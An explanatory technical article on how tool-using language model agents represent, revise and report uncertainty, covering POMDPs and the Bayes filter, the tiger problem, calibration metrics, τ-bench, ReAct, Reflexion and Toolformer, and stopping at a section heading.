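# How tool-using language model agents represent uncertainty: hidden state, belief updating and calibrated confidence

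## Hidden state, belief and confidence

A language model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model produces text that can include tool calls, which are structured requests to outside programs such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. The program returns a result, the model reads it, and the loop repeats. Anything the agent receives from a tool or a person is an observation. The transcript is the running text of past thoughts, tool calls and observations, and the model reads it at each step. The design goes back to ReAct (2022), a prompting method that interleaves written reasoning with actions, and Toolformer (2023), a model that learned to insert tool calls into its own text.

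Airline customer service is a good everyday example, partly because it has a standard test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent serves a customer played by a second language model, using thirteen tools, six of which change the database. It sees only what its queries to the database return. The customer's instructions specify who they are, what they want and what they would settle for, which the agent learns about only through the customer's messages. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent told the customer what they needed to know.

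Suppose a customer asks to move a trip to a later flight. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a request like this to show two ways an agent can fail. One agent asks the customer about everything, including a ticket number it could have looked up, and the task stalls. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. The successful agent asks what the customer prefers, then queries the database for eligibility and seats. The free seats and the meaning of "later" are both part of the latent state, meaning the facts that matter to success but that the agent cannot see directly.

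Agents have become much better at this work. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 35% of the airline tasks. In October 2026, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Flash completed 80.7% of the airline tasks in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and had a 74.0% chance of completing the same task in all three attempts. It still failed roughly one task in five, and an operator would want to be able to identify those failures.

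Three separate questions arise about such an agent:

- Representation: does the agent keep any record of what it cannot see, including how likely the alternatives are?
- Revision: when a result comes back, does that record change in the right direction and by the right amount?
- Confidence: when the agent says it is 80% sure, is it right 80% of the time?

An agent can succeed at one of these and fail at another. It might list both readings of "later" and then discard the correct one because of an irrelevant search result. It might also weigh every result sensibly and still tell each customer that it is certain.

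### The mathematics of acting on what one cannot see

The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It came out of operations research in the 1960s, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave the version that most AI work cites. It has six parts:

- $S$, the set of states the world could be in
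- $A$, the set of actions open to the agent
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$
- $R(s,a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$
- $\Omega$, the set of possible observations
- $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ once action $a$ has led to state $s'$

The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means the agent receives an observation $o$ but never the state $s$ itself.

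*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) models τ-bench as a POMDP whose hidden state has a database part and a user part, and whose actions are either tool calls or messages. Tool calls have fixed effects, but messages do not, because the simulated customer may answer the same question differently on different runs. *τ²-Bench* (2025) also covers customers who act on the world themselves, for instance by changing a setting on their phone with a support agent's guidance. It uses a decentralized POMDP, in which the agent and user both take actions and each receives its own observations.

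The formalism treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information the same way, since in general every action does some of both. For example, stopping to ask a question also takes time, and a driver who goes down a dead end also learns that the road doesn't go through.

Kaelbling and colleagues have the agent carry a belief state from one step to the next, which is a probability distribution $b$ over all the states in $S$. They reject a point estimate, the single most probable state, as insufficient in general. An agent that is lost should perhaps ask for directions, and the most probable location carries no information about whether the agent is lost. A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic for the past, which means that once the agent has $b$, further detail about its earlier actions and observations would add no information about the current state. An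 optimal policy therefore needs only $b$.

Keeping $b$ correct takes two operations at each step, which together make up the Bayes filter. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, set them out separately. The agent begins by predicting the effect of its own action:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

Then it corrects the prediction by the observation. It multiplies each state's probability by how likely that state was to produce what the agent saw, and rescales so that the total is 1:

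$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(s'',a,o)\,\bar b(s'')}$$

An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both operations. A robot is in a corridor of four squares. Square 3 is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west. If a wall at either end blocks the move, the robot stays where it is. After the first move, prediction gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four squares. The robot then observes that it is not at the goal, which rules out square 3, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east with no goal in sight, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Although the robot saw the same blank corridor both times, it learned where it probably was by combining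 what it saw with what it had done.

Prediction is easy to forget. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their algorithm left it out, which gives wrong beliefs whenever actions change the state. An airline agent would make the same error if it canceled a reservation and kept reasoning from the itinerary it had read beforehand.

### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP has two states. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Opening either door resets the game and places the tiger behind a random door.

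With no information the belief is 0.5 for each side, and opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. Listening costs only 1, so the agent listens. Say it hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so prediction changes nothing, and correction gives

$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

The tiger is now probably on the left. Opening the right-hand door is still a bad bet, worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second signal also points left, the belief rises to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, and the same door is worth about +6.7. Had the second signal pointed right, the two would have cancelled and returned the belief to 0.5. Only the difference between the two counts matters:

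| Signals for one side minus signals for the other | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Value of opening the opposite door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45.0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | +9.4 |

An agent whose only record is "the tiger is on the left" has the same record after one signal as after two. It must therefore do the same thing in both situations, although opening the other door loses 6.5 on average after one signal and gains 6.7 after two. If it opens as soon as it has a best guess, it loses an average of 7.5 per game, including 1 for listening. If it never opens, it loses 1 per step indefinitely. An agent that waits until one side has two more signals than the other listens about 2.7 times on average and gains about 4 per game.

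Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the optimal long-run policy is to wait for a lead of two. *Convex Is Back* (2025) describes the same policy as a threshold on belief: listen until the probability for one side is high enough, then open. When a single action remains, the threshold is exactly 0.90, where opening and listening both have an expected value of −1. With two actions left, the best plan is always to listen first, however strong the belief, because the agent loses everything it has learned when it opens a door. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a lead of five signals in the long-run policy, or a belief of about 0.96.

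An agent does not have to write down the number 0.97. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the optimal tiger policy compresses into a small machine that computes no probabilities and only counts how many more growls have come from one side than the other. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) represents the belief in the tiger problem with a set of samples, initially half "left" and half "right". After a growl from the left, the "left" samples get weight 0.85 and the others 0.15, and the reweighted set approximates the new belief. Any adequate representation must distinguish histories that call for different actions, which the counter does and the point estimate does not. The absence of written probabilities in a language model's transcript therefore does not by itself prove that the agent has no belief.

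The tiger problem specifies the probability that an observation is correct, 0.85. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that classical POMDP methods assume the probabilities $T$ and $O$ are known and only the state is hidden, while a language model agent generally has no explicit model of its environment. Nobody tells it how often a search engine returns an outdated page or how often customers misremember their booking dates.

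The model's own predictions are a doubtful substitute for $O$. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to the customer's messages with those assigned by the model that wrote them, and found marked differences. An agent that used its own probabilities for $O$ in the correction step would therefore be using the wrong numbers. Researchers have nevertheless used the tiger problem to test language models directly, most recently with agents that receive an explicit belief at each step.

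### Confidence and how to score it

In the tiger problem, belief and confidence are the same. If an agent believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left and opens the right-hand door, it will be right 97% of the time. In longer tasks the two differ. An airline agent can know exactly which seats are free and still misread the rule on changing a basic economy ticket. Belief is only about the state of the world, but confidence is about the agent's own success, so it has to account for mistakes in reasoning as well as missing information.

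A confidence score is calibrated if it agrees with frequency. Write $c$ for the stated confidence and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Calibration then means

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the agent uses. Discrimination is a different property, the ability of the score to rank successes above failures.

Ten invented rebookings show how the usual measures treat the two. Six succeed and four fail. Four of the successes fall among runs 1 to 5 and the other two among runs 6 to 10. Here are three ways of attaching confidence to the same ten runs:

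| Forecast | Confidence, runs 1–5 (4 succeed) | Confidence, runs 6–10 (2 succeed) | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| Constant | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.313 | 0.71 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate when predictions are grouped into bins by confidence and each bin's gap is weighted by the bin's size. A perfect score is zero. The inflated forecast has a gap of 0.15 in one bin (0.95 against 0.80) and 0.45 in the other (0.85 against 0.40), so its ECE is 0.30.

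The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. In the graded forecast, five runs had a confidence of 0.80, and the four successes contribute 0.04 each and the one failure 0.64. The other five runs had a confidence of 0.40, and the two successes contribute 0.36 each and the three failures 0.16 each. The total over the ten runs is 2.00, so the Brier score is 0.200.

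AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The graded forecast ranks 12 pairs correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 backwards, so its AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance.

The constant forecast is 60% for every run, and the agent succeeds in 60% of runs, so its ECE is zero. However, it gives an operator no reason to check one rebooking before another. The inflated forecast is badly calibrated and has a worse Brier score than the constant forecast, but it ranks the runs exactly as well as the graded forecast does.

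Splitting the Brier score into three terms shows why the forecasts score differently. The first term measures miscalibration and adds to the score, the second measures how well the forecast separates easy cases from hard ones and subtracts from it, and the third depends only on the overall success rate (here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). The graded forecast scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.24, the constant one 0 − 0 + 0.24, and the inflated one 0.1125 − 0.04 + 0.24. Given enough past runs with known outcomes, someone can correct the inflated forecast by mapping 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.85 to 0.40. No such mapping can improve the constant forecast, because it gives every case the same value.

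An agent making a decision needs discrimination to know which cases deserve a second look, and calibration because thresholds like the 0.90 in the tiger problem are absolute. An agent that reports 0.97 confidence when its true accuracy is 0.85 will open the door and lose 6.5 on average, however well its scores rank one door against another.

ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. Suppose the graded forecast's two values were swapped, so that it gave 0.40 for the runs that mostly succeed and 0.80 for those that mostly fail. Its ECE would be 0.40 with narrow bins but 0 with all ten runs in one wide bin, since average confidence and average success are both 0.60. Lin and colleagues note that the choice of bins can change which method scores better in published comparisons, and that small samples bias the estimate. With AUROC, a score that merely tracks run length will appear to detect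 errors if long runs fail more often. This is a serious concern for agents because their runs vary greatly in length.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A single confidence score, even a calibrated one, is not enough to determine how an agent should handle its uncertainty. An airline agent that is 60% sure of its next step might need to ask the user, look something up, recheck what it has already seen or return to an earlier step, depending on why it is unsure.

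Sometimes the request is ambiguous. "A later flight" could mean later the same day or later in the week. Only the customer knows which, so the agent should ask. At other times the agent lacks a fact, such as the ticket's fare class or the current baggage allowance, and should look it up or hand the case to someone who knows.

Tools add another source of uncertainty. Two searches may contradict each other, a program may time out, or a seat count may have been accurate when the agent read it and wrong ten minutes later. Lin and colleagues list verification, repeated queries and outside evidence as the responses to this uncertainty. Stale results belong in the prediction step, because the observation was correct when the agent made it and the world has changed since.

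Errors carried forward are harder to notice. If the agent misreads the travel date early on, every later query can return an accurate answer about the wrong day, and the transcript will look consistent. Another query of the same kind would only return more information about the wrong day, so the agent has to replan or return to the point before the mistake.

Li and colleagues propose separating ambiguity from missing facts by looking at the agent's next action. A model generates several readings of what the user wants and, for each reading, a probability distribution over next actions. Suppose "later" has two equally likely readings, and each points with certainty to a different flight. All the uncertainty is then between the readings, and the agent should ask the user. Suppose instead that under both readings the agent is split evenly between the same two flights because it does not know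 which has seats. The uncertainty is then within each reading, and the agent should query the database. The total uncertainty about the next action is one bit in both cases, so the total alone cannot distinguish them.

They also classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench by whether the missing information lay in the world (89.1%) or with the user (10.9%). Some of that imbalance probably comes from the benchmark. Yao and colleagues wrote and repeatedly revised each customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible, so the simulated customers know exactly what they want, which real customers often don't.

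Much of the literature sorts uncertainty into two older categories, aleatoric (irreducible noise in the data) and epistemic (ignorance that more information would reduce). *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that this distinction no longer holds once a system can interact. Uncertainty about what an ambiguous request means looks irreducible until the agent asks a question, and a gap in knowledge is irreducible in practice if no available source can fill it.

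Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even in simple cases. If a learner has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails, one school calls its epistemic uncertainty maximal because the remaining hypotheses disagree completely, while another calls it nearly minimal because only two hypotheses are left. Formulas do not resolve the conflict, because the same term can be labeled differently. The standard decomposition labels disagreement between hypotheses epistemic, while Li and colleagues, whose hypotheses are readings of the user's goal, label it aleatoric. They present the labels as working names for where the information should come from, which is the part of the distinction an agent can use.

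*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that language models at the time often misidentified the source of their own uncertainty. They tended to call a question ambiguous and seldom reported that they lacked the ability to answer it. An agent with that habit would keep asking the customer questions when the problem was in its own reasoning.

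## ReAct: reasoning and acting over a transcript

Most agents today run some version of a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct*, in which a language model writes its reasoning and its actions into one transcript. Before then, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. Chain-of-thought prompting got a model to write out its reasoning before answering, but the model could draw only on what it had learned in training. Other systems had models choose actions, such as clicks on a web page, without writing out any reasoning between them.

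### Thoughts as actions

At step $t$ the agent has a context, which is the transcript so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

ReAct chooses its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the whole history so far. An optimal POMDP agent could act on its belief $b$ alone, but ReAct has no $b$. A complete transcript arguably contains all the information a belief would, but the model has to infer the hidden facts from it again at every step.

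ReAct's innovation is to count writing as a kind of action. If $\mathcal{L}$ stands for every text the model could write, the agent now chooses from the larger set $\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L}$. Yao and colleagues call a choice $\hat{a}_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$ a thought. It does nothing to the environment and returns no observation. Its only effect is to lengthen the context:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

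In the Bayes filter, a thought should therefore leave the belief unchanged. The prediction step has no change in the world to model, and the correction step has no observation to use. A thought can recall something the model already knew, or work out a consequence of what it has read, but it adds no evidence. However, the model then reads its own thought as part of the context, next to text from outside. Yao and colleagues count it as an advantage that a person can easily tell the two apart, but nothing in the method makes the model weight them differently.

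For question answering, ReAct used Google's PaLM-540B without further training. The prompt contained a few handwritten runs for the model to imitate, six for HotpotQA (questions that require combining two or more Wikipedia passages) and three for FEVER (claims to label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information). The agent could search for a Wikipedia page, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. A search returned the page's first five sentences or a list of similar titles.

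### One run, step by step

One HotpotQA question asks which of two board games came out first, San Marco or About Time. The agent's run went like this:

1. A thought sets out a plan to search for both titles. It asserts nothing about either game.
2. The search for "San Marco" returns text about a place in Venice.
3. A thought asserts that San Marco is a *sestiere* (district) of Venice and that About Time is next. The claim is true, but it is about the wrong San Marco, and the agent does not note that it still knows nothing about the game.
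4. The search for "About Time" finds no page and no similar titles.
5. A thought asserts that About Time is a 2013 film, "So San Marco came out first." The film's date appears in no observation, and the comparison is now between a film and a district of Venice.
6. The agent finishes with "San Marco".

The answer was correct, but the searches had returned nothing about either game, so they gave the agent no reason to prefer one answer to the other. The agent didn't record how sure it was at any step, and its final answer looks the same as it would have if both searches had succeeded.

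One of the handwritten examples in the prompt contains a milder shortcut. The question is which documentary is about Finnish rock groups, *Adam Clayton Powell* or *The Saimaa Gesture*. The plan is to search for both, but the first search shows that *Adam Clayton Powell* is about an American politician, and the next step is to infer that the answer must be *The Saimaa Gesture* without looking it up. That inference is sound if one of the two has to be right, but the example also shows the model that a run can end with half of its plan unchecked and no mention of the omission.

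### The original results

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with prompts that left out the actions, the thoughts or both. They also tested two combinations of ReAct with majority voting, which takes the most common answer from 21 chains of reasoning that the model writes separately.

| Method | HotpotQA (exact match, %) | FEVER (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 |
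| Reasoning alone, majority vote | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote, switching to ReAct if the vote is split | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, switching to majority vote if it runs out of steps | 35.1 | 62.0 |

Compared with reasoning alone, ReAct gained 4.6 points on FEVER and lost 2.0 on HotpotQA. ReAct's scores on both were far below those of specialized systems of the time (89.5 and 67.5) and are now only of historical interest. The gains were larger in interactive tasks, where the baseline was acting alone. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct with its best prompt completed 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the baseline. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it completed 40%, compared with 30%.

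To find out why the two methods failed on HotpotQA, they sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from each and labeled them by hand:

| | ReAct | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Incorrect runs** | | |
| Reasoning error, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | n/a |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, but worded differently from the label | 29% | 28% |
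| **Correct runs** | | |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 6% | 14% |

With access to Wikipedia, the model stopped inventing facts in the runs that went wrong, but it got stuck more often, sometimes repeating the same thoughts and actions until it ran out of steps. Yao and colleagues suspected that the repetition came from their decoding method, which always picked the most probable next word. Repeating a search of an unchanged page gives the agent no new information.

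A true rate of almost 6% could still produce no invented facts in 50 failures. ReAct also invented facts in 6% of its correct runs, and a review of only the failures would have missed the published example, the San Marco run.

### A vote that decides whether to use tools

The closest thing to a model of uncertainty in the paper is the rule for switching from majority voting to ReAct. The model first answers the question $n$ times without tools, at a sampling temperature of 0.7 so that the chains of reasoning differ. Let $v$ be the number of votes for the most common answer. The system then applies one test:

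$$\text{use tools if } v < n/2$$

With 21 samples, an answer with 11 votes stands, and one with 10 sends the question to ReAct.

The vote share $v/n$ measures how consistent the model's answers are. Yao and colleagues treat low agreement as a sign that the model's own knowledge might not support an answer, and the FEVER result suggests they were right. Voting alone scored 60.4 and ReAct alone 60.9, so choosing between them at random for each claim would have scored between the two. The switch scored 64.6, so the vote share must help identify which claims need a search. On HotpotQA, the same switch gained only 0.8 points over voting alone.

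The chains can still agree on a wrong answer. If 19 of the 21 contain the same false date, the system keeps that date and never searches Wikipedia. The paper does not test whether the vote share is calibrated. The rule also depends on how many answers are possible. When a question has only two, as with San Marco and About Time, and every chain ends in one of them, one game always gets at least 11 of the 21 votes. The system then never searches, even if the model is guessing.

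The cutoff of one half is also arbitrary. In the tiger problem, the threshold of 0.90 followed from the rewards and the penalty for listening. Here the threshold is the same no matter how serious a mistake would be or how much time or money a search takes.

The reverse switch, from ReAct to the majority vote, depends on a step count rather than a measure of confidence. The system switches if ReAct has not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. Only 0.84% of correct runs on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER took that long, so there was little to gain from waiting. A run that times out has no answer, so the fallback cannot lower the score. On HotpotQA, it raised ReAct's score from 27.4 to 35.1.

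Both switches happen outside the ReAct loop. The vote takes place once, before the first search, and Yao and colleagues describe no step that passes the result to ReAct. An agent that starts searching because its vote was split 8 to 7 to 6 therefore has no record of the three candidates or their shares, which would have given it a rough starting belief.

### Did the thoughts do the work?

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) challenged the standard explanation of ReAct's success. They argued that ReAct's gains came from the examples in the prompt, which Yao and colleagues had always drawn from the same type of task the agent had to solve. An expanded version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added more models, WebShop and a comparison with actions alone.

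They edited the examples in three ways. To test the placement of thoughts, they gathered them all at the start. To test the content, they replaced each thought with a placebo such as an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. To test similarity, they replaced the names of objects with synonyms ("cabinet" became "cupboard"), or took the examples from a different type of household task. These are some of the success rates in ALFWorld, in percent:

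| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions alone | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms for objects | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

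In the bottom row, where neither example matched the task, every model fell below 7%, even though the task types share up to 80% of their actions. GPT-4 did far better without thoughts than with standard ReAct prompting.

The case against the thoughts themselves is weaker. Placebo thoughts cut Claude 3 Opus's success rate from 56.6% to 30.0%. That drop is too large to be noise, even with only 60 tasks, so the content of the thoughts did matter for that model. Changing the examples also changes the actions they demonstrate, so the collapse in the bottom row cannot show that thoughts are useless. GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate fell similarly, from 46.6% to 10.4%, when all the thoughts were at the start. This looks like a general weakness of prompting those models with examples. The WebShop results add little because no model succeeded more than 8% of the time with any prompt. The critique did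 not test question answering.

Yao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original paper contains some contrary evidence. In one failed ALFWorld run, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. When Yao and colleagues restricted thoughts to the current goal and subgoal, the best success rate fell from 71% to 53%.

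The dispute affects whether an agent's thoughts can be read as a record of what it believes. Bhambri and colleagues found that the action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In those models at least, a sensible thought was poor evidence that the agent would act on it.

### Reflexion: lessons from failed attempts

ReAct keeps no memory of earlier attempts. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extends it by letting an agent retry a task using written lessons from earlier attempts. An actor, often a ReAct agent, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the transcript and writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which is added to the context for the next attempt. The memory usually holds only the last one to three reflections, and the model's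 weights never change.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It went to desk 1, where the observation listed both a mug and a lamp, and picked up the mug. Then it went looking for a lamp. At desk 2 the observation listed no lamp, but the agent wrote that it had found one, tried twice to use it and failed. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and it succeeded on its second attempt at the task.

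Shinn and colleagues found that a common error in failed ReAct runs was that the agent thought it was holding an object it had never picked up, and kept acting on the mistake. The transcript contained the correct information, but the agent wrote a thought that contradicted it. With Reflexion, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts. ReAct with retries but no reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts.

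The lesson about the lamp was useful because the game put everything back in the same place. A similar lesson would not help in the tiger problem, where the tiger moves to a random door after each game. Many real tasks allow no second attempt. An airline agent that cancels the wrong reservation cannot reset the database and try again.

Reflexion also depends on detecting that an attempt failed. In ALFWorld, a simple rule triggered reflection if the same action got the same response more than three times or if the run exceeded 30 actions. On HotpotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent received the result. With this feedback, the accuracy of ReAct with GPT-4 rose from 39% to 51% on 100 questions, but a deployed agent has no answer key. When a question has only two options, feedback that the first answer was wrong also reveals the correct one.

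For programming tasks, the agent wrote its own tests, and the results depended heavily on how good those tests were. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, only 1.4% of the solutions that passed the agent's tests were wrong, and accuracy rose from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of passing solutions were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. A solution that passed all its tests therefore had about a 99% chance of being correct on HumanEval and an 84% chance on MBPP, but the agent could not tell which rate applied. On 50 hard Rust problems, reflecting without any tests reduced accuracy from 60% to 52%, because the agent kept rewriting code that was already correct.

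Developers still use this design. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) combines a ReAct actor with a Reflexion memory of at most three entries and runs the evaluator after every action. When the memory is full, a new lesson replaces the oldest one, regardless of how reliable the old lesson was.

### The loop in trained agents

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason and call tools, so the loop no longer depends on handwritten examples. This removes much of the weakness described in the critique, but the basic loop is the same.

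In an early attempt to train models to use ReAct, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 ReAct runs that had reached correct answers. A fine-tuned model with 62 billion parameters then beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model. But selecting runs by their final answer also keeps those that were right by luck. If 6% of the runs contained invented facts, as in the hand-labeled sample, the model learned from about 180 examples that it could guess when it lacked a fact. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when the reward depends only on the outcome.

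Adding ReAct-style thoughts can also make newer models perform worse. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, required agents to write a thought before every message or tool call. On τ-bench's airline tasks, GPT-5 fell from 50% to 42% and GPT-4.1 from 58% to 52%. There are only 50 airline tasks, so these drops amount to four and three tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.1 improved slightly. But on the larger set of retail tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 73% to 66% and GPT-4o from 64% to 58%. The agents that had to think first told customers less about what they had found and which options were available. Customers cannot see the thoughts, so they have less chance to correct a mistake in them. Performance improved across several model families when the agents were prompted to disclose more.

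### What ReAct represents, revises and reports

ReAct's thoughts sometimes come close to representing hidden state. In one ALFWorld run, the agent needed a knife and listed places where one was likely to be, including cabinets, drawers and countertops. The list had no probabilities, and the agent started with cabinet 1. It came to three closed cabinets and three closed drawers, opened none, and found a knife on the second countertop. If the countertops had held no knife, those six places would have been the obvious ones to try next. The transcript showed that they were closed, but the agent never wrote that they were still unsearched.

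ReAct clearly revises beliefs better than reasoning alone, since each result enters the context before the next decision. Given the claim that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, the model without tools agreed. The ReAct agent looked it up, found the year 2007 and rejected the claim. However, the method has no rule for how much a result should change the agent's belief. A clear date is easy to handle, but the failed search for About Time should have left the agent undecided, and it went straight on to an answer.

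ReAct does not express confidence as a number. One of its FEVER prompt examples contains the thought "I am not sure if this claim is true or not," followed by the label for insufficient information. When the agent was asked whether Soyuz was part of the American space program, it ran two inconclusive searches, repeated that sentence word for word and chose the same label, although the correct one was "refuted". The sentence does not show how unsure the agent was or whether another search would have helped. On HotpotQA the agent lacked even this option, because the examples always end with a definite answer.

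## Toolformer: learning when a tool call helps

ReAct's agents learned to use tools from a few handwritten examples, and the method didn't measure whether a particular call was worth making. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) made that measurement part of training in *Toolformer*. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, a handful of human-written example calls for each tool and had it add calls to ordinary web text. They kept only the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict, and trained the model on those. The tools were a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a calculator, a calendar and a translator into English.

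### From web text to a trained model

The method has five steps:

1. **Sampling.** The model reads the example calls and then a passage of text. At each position it gives some probability to a special marker that opens a call. By default, the method keeps up to five positions where that probability exceeds 5%, and samples up to five calls at each.
2. **Executing.** The tools run every sampled call and return their replies as text.
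3. **Filtering.** The method discards calls whose replies do not help the model predict what comes next in the passage.
4. **Fine-tuning.** The surviving calls and replies go back into the passages at the positions where the model proposed them, and GPT-J trains on the result.
5. **Decoding.** When the trained model finishes writing a call, generation pauses. The tool runs, its reply enters the text, and the model continues from there.

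### The loss filter

The filter works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the tokens of the passage, $i$ the position of the call, and $\mathbf{z}$ any extra text placed in front of the passage. The weighted loss is

$$L_i(\mathbf{z}) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i}\,\log p(x_j \mid \mathbf{z}, x_{1:j-1})$$

The weights are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens after the call and zero after that, so a reply has to be useful almost immediately. For a call $c$ with reply $r$, the method computes two losses:

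$$L_i^+ = L_i(c, r) \qquad\qquad L_i^- = \min\big(L_i(\text{nothing}),\; L_i(c \text{ without } r)\big)$$

Toolformer keeps a call if $L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f$, where $\tau_f$ is a threshold, $L_i^+$ is the loss on the following tokens given the call and its result, and $L_i^-$ is the smaller of the losses with no call and with the call but no result. It uses the minimum because a question can help the model even without an answer. The model can infer from "Where was Joe Biden born?" that a place name is coming, and that improvement should not be credited to the reply.

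Take the passage "Joe Biden was born in Scranton", and treat "Scranton" as one token. Suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.05 with no call, the question alone doesn't help, and the reply raises the probability to 0.6. The other tokens are unchanged, so they cancel:

$$L_i^- - L_i^+ = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(-\ln 0.05 + \ln 0.6) = \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 12 \approx 0.83$$

The call passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 1.0. Schick and colleagues used 1.0 for question answering, search and the calendar, so they would drop this call. The same improvement from the calculator or the translator would pass, because they lowered the threshold to 0.5 for those two tools to get enough training examples. If the question alone had raised the probability to 0.3, the reply would have contributed only (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23, and the call would fall below both thresholds.

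With a threshold of 1.0, even a perfect reply would have narrowly failed, because raising the true token's probability from 0.05 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.9986. A call that affects only the next token can pass only if the model gave the true token a probability below $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. Longer answers need a smaller improvement per token. If the answer fills all five weighted tokens, each has to become about 2.7 times as likely. The filter therefore favors calls in places where the model would have predicted the text poorly without them, which gives the trained model at least an indirect signal about what it doesn't know.

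### What the filter measures

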